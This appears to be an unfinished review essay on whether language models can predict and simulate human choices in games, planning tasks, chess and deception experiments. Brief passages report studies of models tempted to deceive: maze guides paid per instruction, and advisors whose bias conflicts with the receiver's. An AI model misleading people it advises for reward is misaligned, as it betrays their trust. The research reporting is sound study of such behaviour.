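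A language model can correctly predict a player's next choice and still fail to act on that prediction, as Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They used simple two-player games, including the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. A fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4, a 2023 model, did well in games that reward self-interest, but in the Battle of the Sexes it kept choosing its own favorite even when its partner alternated. It could predict the alternation when asked. It coordinated better when the prompt told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, and this also helped when it played with people.

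### How Centaur learned from human choices

The models above were all general-purpose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur specifically to predict people's choices. Centaur is the fine-tuned model from the comparison at the start, where it did well at matching groups but poorly at winning games.

The training data, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text, with the instructions, what the person saw and chose on each trial, and what happened next. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The text describes how leafy and branchy each tree is, then gives the key the person pressed and the resulting points.

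The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. A model of this kind processes text by multiplying lists of numbers, X, by large fixed tables, W. Binz and colleagues left those tables alone and added a small correction to each, so that the result became

XW + αXL₁L₂.

L₁ and L₂ are narrow, trainable matrices, and α scales their effect. The additions were only 0.15 percent of the original model's size. Training penalized only errors in predicting human choices, so Centaur didn't learn to write instructions or feedback. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

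Binz and colleagues held back 10 percent of the people in each experiment for testing. They then tested their model on experiments increasingly different from the training data. They compared it with the original Llama and with behavioral models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The scores are average log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialized behavioral models |
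|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | −0.44 | −0.58 | −0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | −0.51 | −0.63 | −0.61 |
| Task with a third option added | −0.42 | −0.62 | −0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new kind of task | −1.65 | −1.92 | none available |

A score of −0.44 means the model gave the actual choice a typical probability of 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for −0.58. Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the specialized behavioral models did in all but one experiment. The new story replaced treasure-hunting spaceships with magic carpets but kept the task the same. The third test added an option to a task in which people repeatedly choose between two uncertain rewards.

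Little of this data seems to involve an opponent. Binz and colleagues don't count the experiments that do, but they describe the data as mainly about learning and decision-making, and they list economic games among the areas they plan to add. They also tested Centaur on several kinds of experiment outside the training data, including the repeated games of Akata and colleagues, and report that it predicted people well there too. But on the economic games in *BehaviorBench*, it had the largest next-move error of the five models compared earlier. Its record is much stronger on tasks without an opponent than on games where players react to each other.

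### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Centaur could in principle score well without using the description of a task at all. If people tend to press the same key several times in a row, a model can predict many choices from the keys alone. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They changed the text in three ways:

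| Text given to Centaur | Tasks where it beat the specialized behavioral models | Tasks where it beat the original Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions, but the full record of trials | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| A false instruction always to answer J, plus the full record | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Only the person's past choices | 2 of 4 | not reported |

Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it made some use of the text that was removed. But Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns and doesn't truly understand instructions.

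The test without instructions is weak evidence for this, because the record still describes the trees, the choices and the points, and a person could work out most of the task from those. The test with the false instruction is more informative, but how to interpret it depends on Centaur's purpose. If Centaur is meant to predict the next choice in an existing record, it is right to ignore an instruction that the person plainly didn't follow. If it is meant to simulate someone who receives that instruction, it should press J every time, as that person would.

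Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and, for eight of them, removed information step by step in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing survived:

(ln k − loss with the shortened text) / (ln k − loss with the full text)

The loss is the negative log-likelihood, so random guessing among k options has a loss of ln k, which is about 0.69 for two options. If a model's loss on a two-option task rises from 0.44 to 0.48 when the instructions are removed, its advantage over random guessing falls from 0.25 to 0.21, so it keeps about 84 percent of that advantage.

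| Text given to the models | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Details of trials and feedback replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −12% |
| Little more than the past choices | −26% |

A negative figure means that the models did worse than random guessing. Oh and Gobet therefore confirm that instructions matter little, but find that the models depend heavily on what people saw and what happened after they chose. In a second test, they shuffled the order of earlier trials. Predictions hardly changed in a task where each trial was independent, but did change in one where each question depended on the previous answer.

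This is good evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, that past choices explain everything. The experiments cover many more tasks than Liu and Ding's. But Oh and Gobet tested their own models, which have at most 14 billion parameters, rather than Centaur.

Their work also shows that little of Centaur's success depends on its size. With larger corrections to the tables than Centaur used, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new people as well as the researchers' own copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Size mattered much more on 18 experiments outside the training data. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on those experiments, although all fourteen had beaten it on Psych-101. Fine-tuning on many experiments is therefore a reliable way to predict new people in those experiments, but it is much less reliable for new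 experiments.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that fine-tuning may not always be necessary, even for a familiar task. They gave other models background information about the spaceship task but didn't train them on it. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, with no statistically significant difference.

### Prediction without explanation

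Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but question whether this helps explain the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that these should rule out some behavior. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall the longer ago they were formed. Centaur's method has no such limits. Fine-tuning would probably have reproduced data from creatures whose memories worked that way just as well.

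*Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a similar argument and adds that Centaur behaves very implausibly when researchers change an experiment or give it absurd instructions. Orr and colleagues also point out that many of the people in Psych-101 saw pictures or had to respond under time pressure, while Centaur received a written description. Nobody has tested whether people would choose the same way if they were given the written version.

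The original study addresses part of this. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a task in which people predicted the choices of either humans or an artificial agent in economic games. Like the people, Centaur predicted the human choices well (64 percent correct) and the artificial agent's choices badly (35 percent). So the finished model has human tendencies, even if the same method could have produced others. This doesn't answer the objection about mechanisms, because Centaur still doesn't show where those tendencies come from.

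Binz and colleagues argue that an accurate predictor can help researchers find an explanation. They studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after reading four experts' ratings. They used a reasoning model to generate a rule, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than the three rules in the original study but much worse than Centaur did. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. A new formula that weighed both considerations together fitted as well as Centaur. On a measure where lower is better, the formula scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and the first rule 181.7.

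Oh and Gobet recommend much the same use. A well-trained predictor gives an estimate of how much of people's behavior is predictable, and so how much a theory has left to explain. I think this is the strongest case for Centaur, and it holds even if Centaur isn't a theory of the mind. But the predictor must be accurate on the task in question, which so far is much better established for the experiments in Psych-101 than for games between people.

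### Training a predictor on simulated people

A model can also help predict people by producing training data for a smaller predictor. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, tried this with a persuasion game. In each of ten rounds, a travel agent has seven reviews of a hotel and shows one to a customer, who decides whether to go. The agent gains a point whenever the customer goes. The customer gains a point by going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one.

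The agents were programs with six strategies. A greedy agent always shows the best review. An honest agent shows the best review if the hotel is good and the worst if it is bad. So customers have to judge both the review and the agent's past behavior. In 2022, 210 people played the game on their phones and made 71,579 decisions.

Shapira and colleagues had five models play the customer thousands of times, with short instructions such as to behave like an optimist or to care about the hotel's location. They trained small predictors on these simulated choices and tested them on 100 real people. A predictor trained on 110 other people was right a little under 78 percent of the time. Here is how the same kind of predictor did after training on choices by Qwen-2-72B, a 2024 model from Alibaba:

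| Simulated customers | Correct predictions about real people |
|---|---|
| 64 | 77.1% |
| 256 | 77.7% |
| 1,024 | 78.6% |
| 4,096 | 79.1% |

The simulated data did better by between one and two percentage points, and only because there was so much more of it. Only Qwen's choices produced this gain. Training on choices by the other four models gave lower accuracy than training on choices by the 110 people, with Llama 3 8B reaching only about 72 percent. The researchers needed human data to find out that Qwen worked best. They also used the same six agents in training and testing, so the result doesn't show that training on simulated customers helps predict people's choices when they face a new kind of agent.

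The predictors trained only on simulated choices were also less well calibrated. When a well-calibrated predictor gives a 70 percent chance that people will go to a hotel, they go about 70 percent of the time. Adding choices from the 110 real people to the simulated ones improved both calibration and accuracy.

Shapira and colleagues got the best results by using the human data twice. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data from the 110 people and used it to simulate new customers. A predictor trained on these simulated customers was right 80.1 percent of the time, even though the same model had been the worst source of data before fine-tuning. Adding the original human data to the predictor's training set left accuracy unchanged but cut the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.08.

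The simulated data was useful partly because of how the simulated customers reacted to earlier rounds. Predictors trained on customers who considered only the current review did worse, at 76.6 percent. Predictors also did worse when the fine-tuned model could see only the last one or two rounds. With the honest agent, however, the review alone is a good guide, and the simpler customers were better training data. Models that reacted to past results more like people produced more useful data, though this comparison covers only a handful of models.

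### Why simulating a whole game is harder

When a forecaster has a person's record, a wrong prediction doesn't carry over to the next round, because the forecaster predicts from the person's real choices. A model that simulates the person from the beginning has to build on its own earlier choices, including ones that no such person would have made.

Small errors can therefore have large effects. Suppose a person repeats her previous choice 90 percent of the time and a model estimates 95 percent. The error barely affects the model's forecasts. Its best guess is still that she will repeat her choice, which is right 90 percent of the time, and its average log-likelihood falls only from −0.33 to −0.35. But when the model generates its own choices, its streaks average 20 choices, while hers average 10. In a game, the opponent would notice the longer streaks and respond to them, which would make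 the model's choices differ even more from hers.

The record also contains much of what makes the person different from others. After 50 rounds, a forecaster can see that she is cautious or tends to repeat her choices, without knowing why. A simulation has to supply these traits itself, and in the right proportions if it is meant to represent a group.

Wang and colleagues tested their programs on the easier task of choosing one move at a time in real games. The resulting win rates closely matched the real ones, but the programs chose each move from the real record of earlier rounds, so mistakes could not build up.

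Binz and colleagues consider simulation without such a record a much stronger test, and Centaur did well on the two learning tasks they tried. In one, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In the spaceship task, it reproduced the mixture of people who mostly repeat choices that were just rewarded and people who plan using their knowledge of where each spaceship goes. This is encouraging because a model that imitated only the average person would have missed the mixture, though neither task has an opponent who reacts to the player's choices.

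The evidence from games with a second player is less favorable, but also older. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games between November 2023 and January 2024. In a single round, the chatbots sent about as much money as people did. They differed more from people when repaying trust or playing several rounds, and their reactions to the other player's moves looked random. The human comparison group was 82 women from an earlier experiment. Each chatbot made the choices for both players, so the study can't separate errors in simulating one player from errors in simulating the other.

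## Planning in board games and spatial tasks

People are harder to predict in board games because a player has to work out what a move would lead to several turns later, and nobody else can see this planning. Researchers use her moves to infer how far ahead she looked.

Researchers represent people's choices with a behavioral model that searches a tree of moves. The tree starts at the current position and branches into each move the player could make, then each reply the opponent could make, and so on. The behavioral model scores the positions where the branches end, for example by counting how many pieces each side has in a row, and uses those scores to rate the moves available now. Its depth is the number of moves it looks ahead, counting both players' moves. Researchers try different depths and find the one that makes people's choices most probable.

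Suppose a player can make move A or move B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. Higher scores are better for the player.

| Move | Score right after the move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Value when looking two moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | −4 | −4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the player, so A is really worth −4 and B is worth 1. Passing scores back up the tree this way is called minimax, because the player picks the largest of these smallest values. A player who looks one move ahead plays A, and one who looks two moves ahead plays B.

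People don't always choose the move they rate highest, so the behavioral model gives each move a probability proportional to e raised to its value. At depth one, A has a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 88 percent. At depth two, it has a probability of e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e¹), or about 0.7 percent. If the player chooses A, the log-likelihood is −0.13 at depth one and −5.0 at depth two. It's hard to infer a player's depth from one choice, but thousands of choices can distinguish the two depths. The estimated depth also depends on the scoring rule. A player who judges positions very well and looks one move ahead could make the same moves as a player who judges them more crudely and looks three moves ahead.

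People's planning depth varies. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first attempts at gem-collecting puzzles with those of planners of depth one to eight. The planner that matched people best was usually the one with just enough depth to solve the puzzle.

### Four-in-a-row

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this method to language models in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board until one has four in a line. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues had already fitted a search of this kind to people's moves in the same game, which is probably much rarer than chess in training text.

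The researchers held a tournament among 27 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Every pair played four games, 1,404 in total. The companies behind the proprietary models release only summaries of the models' reasoning, so the rest of the analysis covers 14 models whose full reasoning was available, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families among others. These 14 models produced 9,696 reasoning traces. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves it mentioned, and the researchers checked a sample against trees people had made by hand.

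The greatest depth in a trace averaged 1.78 moves across the 14 models, and individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. The earlier study estimated people's depth at 4 to 6 moves, with experts at the higher end.

These figures measure different things because the human depth is inferred from choices and the models' depth from their written traces. A model may look further ahead than it writes down, or write down moves that have no effect on its choice. A fairer comparison would fit the same search model to the moves of both humans and language models, without using the traces.

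Chen and colleagues did test whether the models used the deeper moves they wrote down. They fitted a behavioral model in which the value of a position is

(1 − γ) × its own score + γ × the value passed back from later moves.

With γ = 1 this is full minimax, and with γ = 0 it ignores everything after the player's own move. In the example above, A is worth 3 − 7γ and B is worth 1 whatever γ is, so B is the better move when γ is above 2/7. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model that could be fitted. Only the version that ignored later moves predicted the choice correctly in 1,236 turns, and only full minimax did in 512. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that deeper search predicted people's moves better.

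The researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had them choose again:

| Text deleted | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0–2% |
| The final decision and everything about the rejected move with the most analysis | 0–1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32–60% |
| The same, except for the chosen move's immediate consequences | 3–5% |
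| The same, except for its immediate and later consequences | 2–4% |

Restoring the text about immediate consequences nearly always restored the original move, and restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference. Together with the fitted values of γ, this is good evidence that these models choose short-sightedly. It is not quite conclusive, because a paragraph about immediate consequences could include a judgment that the model reached by looking further ahead. Choosing short-sightedly may be sensible if the models often get later positions wrong. It is unknown whether the strongest models of 2026 also choose this way.

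Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but searching deeper made no difference once the researchers controlled for the number of moves considered. The more successful models also gave more weight to their opponent's threats. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the deletion test because they cover so few models. Still, a model that plays this way would be a poor simulation of an experienced human player, even if it won as many games.

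### People new to a game

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied beginners. In the study, 302 people played 41 games, made up of tic-tac-toe and unfamiliar variants of it. The variants changed the size of the board, the number of pieces needed in a row, or whether completing a row won or lost. Each person played each game only once. The researchers compared the players' 9,892 moves with three behavioral models: one that looks a single move ahead, one that looks about five moves ahead and scores positions in a more sophisticated way, and one that moves at random.

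The one-move version predicted people best overall and was the best fit in 37 of the 41 games. The move a person made was typically about 1.7 times as likely under this version as under the five-move version, and about twice as likely as under random play. The one-move version did worse on unusual variants, such as those in which completing a row loses. Late in a game, when fewer moves are left to consider, the deeper versions did about as well as the one-move version.

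So the gap between models and people in four-in-a-row depends on which people are compared. Chen and colleagues also make this point, noting that the models write out lookahead as an expert might, but their choices resemble a beginner's. A model could therefore be a reasonable stand-in for first-time players, though it would have to match their actual moves as well as their depth of lookahead.

Collins and colleagues also showed 314 other people recordings of the games, paused them, and asked where the player would move next. The one-move behavioral model gave the actual moves about as much probability as these people did. A language model that predicts beginners' moves could be scored on the same positions and compared with these people.

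### Predicting human chess moves

Systems can predict human chess moves without planning ahead. Maia, which Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a neural network trained to predict the move a person would play in a given position. It learned only from human games and doesn't search through future moves. The original version had a separate network for each range of player ratings. Maia-2 uses one network for all ratings, and a later system, Allie, also accounts for how much time the players have.

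The usual measure is accuracy, meaning how often the system's top choice matches the move the person played. Chess players have more than 30 legal moves on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024; the title refers to teams of people and machines, not the Centaur model). *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) compared several systems on fast games from the website Lichess. The last column shows the average probability each system gave to the person's move.

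| System | How it works | Moves matched | Probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | Network built to win | 41% | 31% |
| Maia | Trained on human games, one network per rating range | 50% | 38% |
| Maia-2 | Trained on human games, one network for all ratings | 52% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | General language model given the game as text | 55% | not available |
| UniMaia | Leela adjusted by written instructions and human games | 55% | 42% |
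| Allie | Trained on human games, ratings and time limits | 56% | 44% |

Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a general model from 2023, predicted human moves more accurately than both versions of Maia and came within about 1.5 percentage points of Allie. Siu and Istead gave it a game record in standard notation, headed by the players' ratings and the time limit, and had it write the next move, rather than asking it how a person of a certain strength would play. This is close to plain text continuation, and such models were probably trained on many game records. They chose this old model because earlier tests had found that newer GPT models often produce illegal moves.

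Some of the test games may also have been in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's training data. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the test set as games from 2022, without the opening moves, which a system could easily memorize. Removing the openings helps, but the games were public well before the model came out.

The specialized systems still have a practical advantage because they give a probability for every legal move, so researchers can measure how well they match the whole spread of human choices. Siu and Istead took only one move per position from GPT-3.5, so it has no figure in the last column. When that move was illegal, they replaced it with a random legal one. But Maia and Allie play only chess, while a general model can at least attempt any game a researcher can describe.

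Predictors of human chess moves have continued to improve. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer*, the most accurate so far. Its training games run from January 2023 to July 2025, so they don't overlap with the test set.

Predicting a particular player is harder. According to *Matilda*, adjusting Maia to a single player raises accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but requires at least 5,000 of that person's games; with about 1,000, the unadjusted version is often better. A later method, Maia4All, starts from similar players and requires only about 20 games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes accuracy as a measure because it doesn't capture how much real players vary their choices.

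Maia has also learned some human habits. *Modeling the Centaur* found that Maia's recommendations favored captures and checks more than Leela's did, as people's moves do, but didn't show people's reluctance to move pieces backward.

### Routes that hide a destination

Chess players can see the whole board, so they can mislead an opponent only by disguising their plans. Someone walking through a city can also disguise a plan, by choosing a route that makes an observer guess the wrong destination.

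Observers usually assume that people take fairly short routes. Suppose a walker takes five steps through a grid of streets and ends up five steps closer to a café but only one step closer to a library. She has wasted no steps if she is going to the café and four if she is going to the library. If the two destinations seemed equally likely at first, a common behavioral model of the observer gives each a probability proportional to e⁻ʷ, where w is the number of wasted steps. The café now has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98 percent. If the walker is actually going to the library, she has fooled this observer for now.

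An observer who expects people to wander is harder to fool. If four wasted steps count only as much as one did before, the observer gives the café a 73 percent chance of being the destination. If the observer expects people to walk completely at random, the route reveals nothing about the destination, and the walker may as well go straight to the library.

In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) wrote a program that uses this kind of observer to plan misleading routes. Its routes either head toward a false destination (exaggeration) or keep all destinations about equally likely (ambiguity). They tested the exaggerated routes on 320 people, who each saw the first part of one route and guessed where it was going. People guessed wrong ten times as often with these routes as with the shortest route, and twice as often as with routes from an earlier program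 that made only local improvements.

In that map, the simple rule of visiting the false destination first worked about as well. In a second study, with 240 people and four possible destinations, the program that took the observer's guesses into account was much more deceptive than this rule. The rule picked the false destination closest to the real one, so its route was the same as the shortest route to the real destination.

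People in these studies had no particular reason to expect a trick, but in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) warned 69 people that the traveler might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, their guesses were close to chance. They also distrusted honest routes early on, giving false destinations more probability than the real one. Some of the most deceptive routes were more than four times as long as the shortest route.

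Every misleading route also has a last deceptive point, after which the observer's best guess is the real destination. Detours past that point gain the traveler nothing. None of these programs was a language model.

### The snack-theft task

People can plan such deceptions themselves. In the Stanford study *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed people floor plans of apartments with two roommates and a fridge. One group of 50 drew a route for a roommate to fetch a snack and return to her room. Another 50 drew a route for a roommate to steal someone else's snack and avoid suspicion, given that she would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back. Everyone drew routes for both roommates in nine apartments.

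The researchers predicted these routes with a behavioral model based on level-k reasoning. An ordinary suspect takes a short route, and a naive detective assumes this and accuses whoever would be more likely to pass the crumbs. A sophisticated suspect anticipates that detective and chooses a route with a low value of

w × length + (1 − w) × chance of being accused.

The best-fitting w was 0.7. For example, if the direct route has a length of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a 90 percent chance of an accusation, its weighted sum is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. A short detour with a length of 0.3 and a 40 percent chance is worth taking because its sum is lower, at 0.33. A long detour with a length of 0.6 and a 20 percent chance has a sum of 0.48, so it is not worth taking.

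Thieves' return routes were about two tiles longer than those of people fetching a snack honestly. Their routes to the fridge, during which no crumbs would fall, were about the same length as honest people's. In the behavioral model, thieves' return routes were 4.5 tiles longer, so the model got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size.

Teo and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4o, with the same pictures, nearly the same instructions, and a list of where the walls and furniture were. They asked it 50 times for each route. Only 28 percent of its answers were valid routes, and most of the others went through walls or broke other rules. The valid routes were usually direct whether or not GPT-4o was playing a thief, and its return routes weren't longer when it was. GPT-4o failed to simulate the human deception, but it struggled so much with the floor plans that this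 is weak evidence about how well it understands the way a thief would think.

In a second experiment, 100 other people saw crumbs on the floor and judged which roommate had taken the snack. Half knew the culprit might have tried to mislead them, and these people were less certain. This time GPT-4o gave usable answers 47 percent of the time. Its average judgments correlated with people's at 0.78 when the suspects were honest and 0.83 when they might be deceptive.

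Those correlations are less impressive when compared with a simple alternative. A program that treated all routes as equally likely, with no theory of deception and nothing fitted to people's answers, reached 0.94 in both cases. People may have judged mostly by how close the crumbs were to each room, since a rule based only on distances reached 0.95, though it was fitted to their answers.

### Hide-and-seek and mazes

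A simpler game provides better data on where people hide. In *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations* (DiBerardino and Anderson, 2025), 281 students played hide-and-seek on a computer against simulated children, in houses with two to seven rooms. Each child hid and searched with fixed odds, which the students could see on the screen.

Suppose a child hides in the kitchen 75 percent of the time and in the bedroom 25 percent. A player who always searches the kitchen will find her in 75 percent of rounds. Many students instead came close to matching the odds. Exact matching would mean searching the kitchen 75 percent of the time, and would find her in 62.5 percent of rounds. When the student hides and the child searches with the same odds, the student does best by always hiding in the bedroom. DiBerardino and Anderson use the term "antimatching" for the counterpart of matching,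 which is to reverse the odds and hide in the bedroom 75 percent of the time.

With more than two rooms, there is no obvious way to reverse the odds. The researchers propose reflecting each probability around 1/n, where n is the number of rooms, so that if a child searches a room with probability p, an antimatching student hides there with probability 2/n − p. If the child searches three rooms 50, 25 and 25 percent of the time, the student hides in them about 17, 42 and 42 percent of the time. If the child searches one of the three rooms 80 percent of the time, the formula gives that room a negative probability, so the researchers use the nearest valid probabilities instead.

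Most students came close to mixing the best choice with matching when they searched, and with antimatching when they hid. This gives researchers a simple baseline for predicting hiding places. The task doesn't test deception, because the child's odds never changed and no choice could mislead her. To predict people's choices, a language model would need to reproduce the mixture. If it picked the same room every time, as models often do when they should randomize, it might win more rounds than people while hiding much less like them.

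To predict where people will go, a model also has to understand the map. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on mazes in two formats. With instructions to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86 percent of the smallest mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but only 34 percent when it showed the maze as a grid of characters. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 78 percent of the small mazes in list form with those instructions and almost none without them. The study had no human comparison, and it accepted only routes that exactly matched the stored solution, so some good alternatives may have counted as failures. But the large difference between formats means that a poor result on one floor plan, like GPT-4o's, may come largely from the format.

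Errors of this kind also make it hard to tell when the models themselves are being deceptive. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) had models guide an explorer through a maze and paid the guide for each instruction, which rewarded longer routes. They counted a recommendation as deceptive if it wasn't on a shortest route. A guide that misread the maze would also meet that definition, without trying to mislead anyone.

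### How to test whether a model can predict spatial deception

Very few studies compare language models with people who deceive through movement, and I know of none that directly tests whether a model can predict what those people will do. The snack-theft study comes closest, but GPT-4o played both the thief and the detective itself.

A direct test could use the same task with new apartments, so that no model could have seen the results. People would play both thief and detective for money, and thieves would earn more when a real detective accused the wrong roommate. For each apartment, the researchers would describe perhaps twenty possible routes in words and ask the model how likely a person is to take each one, first when fetching a snack honestly and then when stealing it. Listing the routes would prevent the model from proposing ones that go through walls. The researchers would also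 ask which routes are shortest and which pass the other roommate's door, to check whether the model understood the map.

The researchers could then score the forecasts by log-likelihood on the routes people took. Random guessing among twenty routes scores about −3.0. The model should also beat a rule that favors short routes and the level-k behavioral model, fitted to different people, and the researchers could compare its score with those of other people who know the task. The difference between the two conditions would be the most informative result. Because people's detours are short, a model that predicts direct routes for everybody could score fairly well overall and still miss the deception completely.

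Each participant should play the thief in several apartments, so that the researchers can give the model that person's first few routes and ask it to predict the next one. They could measure deception separately by having the model choose routes for thieves and counting how often human detectives accuse the wrong roommate.

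## Lying and bluffing in controlled games

Economists study lying with the sender-receiver game. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message about it, which may be false. The receiver then makes a choice that affects what both players earn. The message is cheap talk, meaning that it is free to send and binds neither player.

The best-known human lying rates come from Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment, *Deception: The Role of Consequences*. In each pair of players, only the sender knew how much options A and B would pay each of them. The sender sent a message saying which option would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then picked one. Option A always paid the receiver more and B always paid the sender more, so the sender could gain by lying. Gneezy also had other people choose between A and B themselves, without sending a message, so they didn't need to lie to get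 the option they wanted.

| Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | Senders who lied | People who chose B when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

People lied more when they gained more and less when the receiver lost more. Many who would take the money openly wouldn't lie for it. If everyone who lied would also have taken the money openly, about 40 to 58 percent of the people willing to take it were willing to lie for it.

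Gneezy's receivers did not know that the sender's interests conflicted with theirs. In *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) studied receivers who knew that there might be a conflict. An object and both players were each randomly black or white, and a player wanted the object only if its color matched their own. The sender saw all three colors and sent the receiver a true or false message about the object's color. When the sender didn't want the object, the receiver's choice had no effect on the sender's earnings, so lying could not earn the sender more. Senders still lied often. An honest message would have let the receiver earn more than the sender, and the researchers attribute much of the lying to envy, which they had measured separately. About 40 percent of senders behaved as if they cared both about lying and about who earned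 more, and 30 percent as if they cared only about their own money.

### Why people tell more truth than theory predicts

In the standard theory, players care only about money, so receivers should believe a message only as far as their interests agree with the sender's. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang found in 2006 that senders revealed less as interests diverged, but more than the theory predicts. One explanation is that people dislike lying. Another is level-k reasoning, since a sender who thinks only a step or two ahead may tell the truth or exaggerate in a way the receiver can see through.

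Receivers also depart from the theory. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) reviews experiments in which receivers trusted messages too much, although receivers in another experiment were too cautious.

The next four studies tested models in games with messages, but none had people do the same task, so their results can't show how closely the models resemble people.

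### Advice when interests conflict

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on a game that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982. The sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it to the receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants the pick to be as close as possible to the true number, while the sender wants it to be higher than the true number by a fixed amount, called the bias.

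Suppose the bias is 0.12. If the receiver believed every message, a sender who saw 0.50 would say 0.62. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.12, so the sender would want to add more, and so on. No equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals the exact number.

The sender can still credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.26. The receiver then picks the middle of that range, which is 0.13 for a low number and 0.63 for a high one. A sender who sees exactly 0.26 wants a pick of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both of those picks, so she does equally well with either message. If her number is lower, she prefers the low pick, and if it is higher, she prefers the high one, so she never gains by lying about the range. When the bias is smaller, the sender can credibly distinguish more ranges.

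The table compares this equilibrium with what the models revealed. A score of 1 means the message reveals the number fully (to within a twentieth of the scale), and 0 means it reveals nothing. The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which gave too many answers in the wrong format.

| Bias | Ranges in equilibrium | Information revealed in equilibrium | Information revealed by models |
|---|---|---|---|
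| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically stated the true number plus their bias. Telling them to maximize their own payoff, instead of telling them that honesty was important, made almost no difference.

Whether stating the true number plus the bias counts as honest depends on the receiver. The researchers used a statistical program that had learned from the models' own messages, so it could subtract the bias and recover the true number. A person who took the same message literally would pick exactly what the sender wanted. A level-1 sender would also send this message, because she expects the receiver to believe her.

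Revealing everything also gave the sender a better result against the statistical receiver. With a bias of 0.12, the average squared distance between the receiver's pick and the sender's preferred pick was about 0.014 if the sender revealed everything and 0.050 if she used the two equilibrium ranges. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore don't show what the models would do if being vague gave the sender a better result.

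The reasoning models could find the equilibrium with a hint. When the prompt specified how many ranges there should be, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84 to 99 percent of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. The four models without reasoning training almost never did so. The formula for the ranges is standard, so the reasoning models may have reproduced it from training data rather than derived it.

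### Lies that nobody asked for

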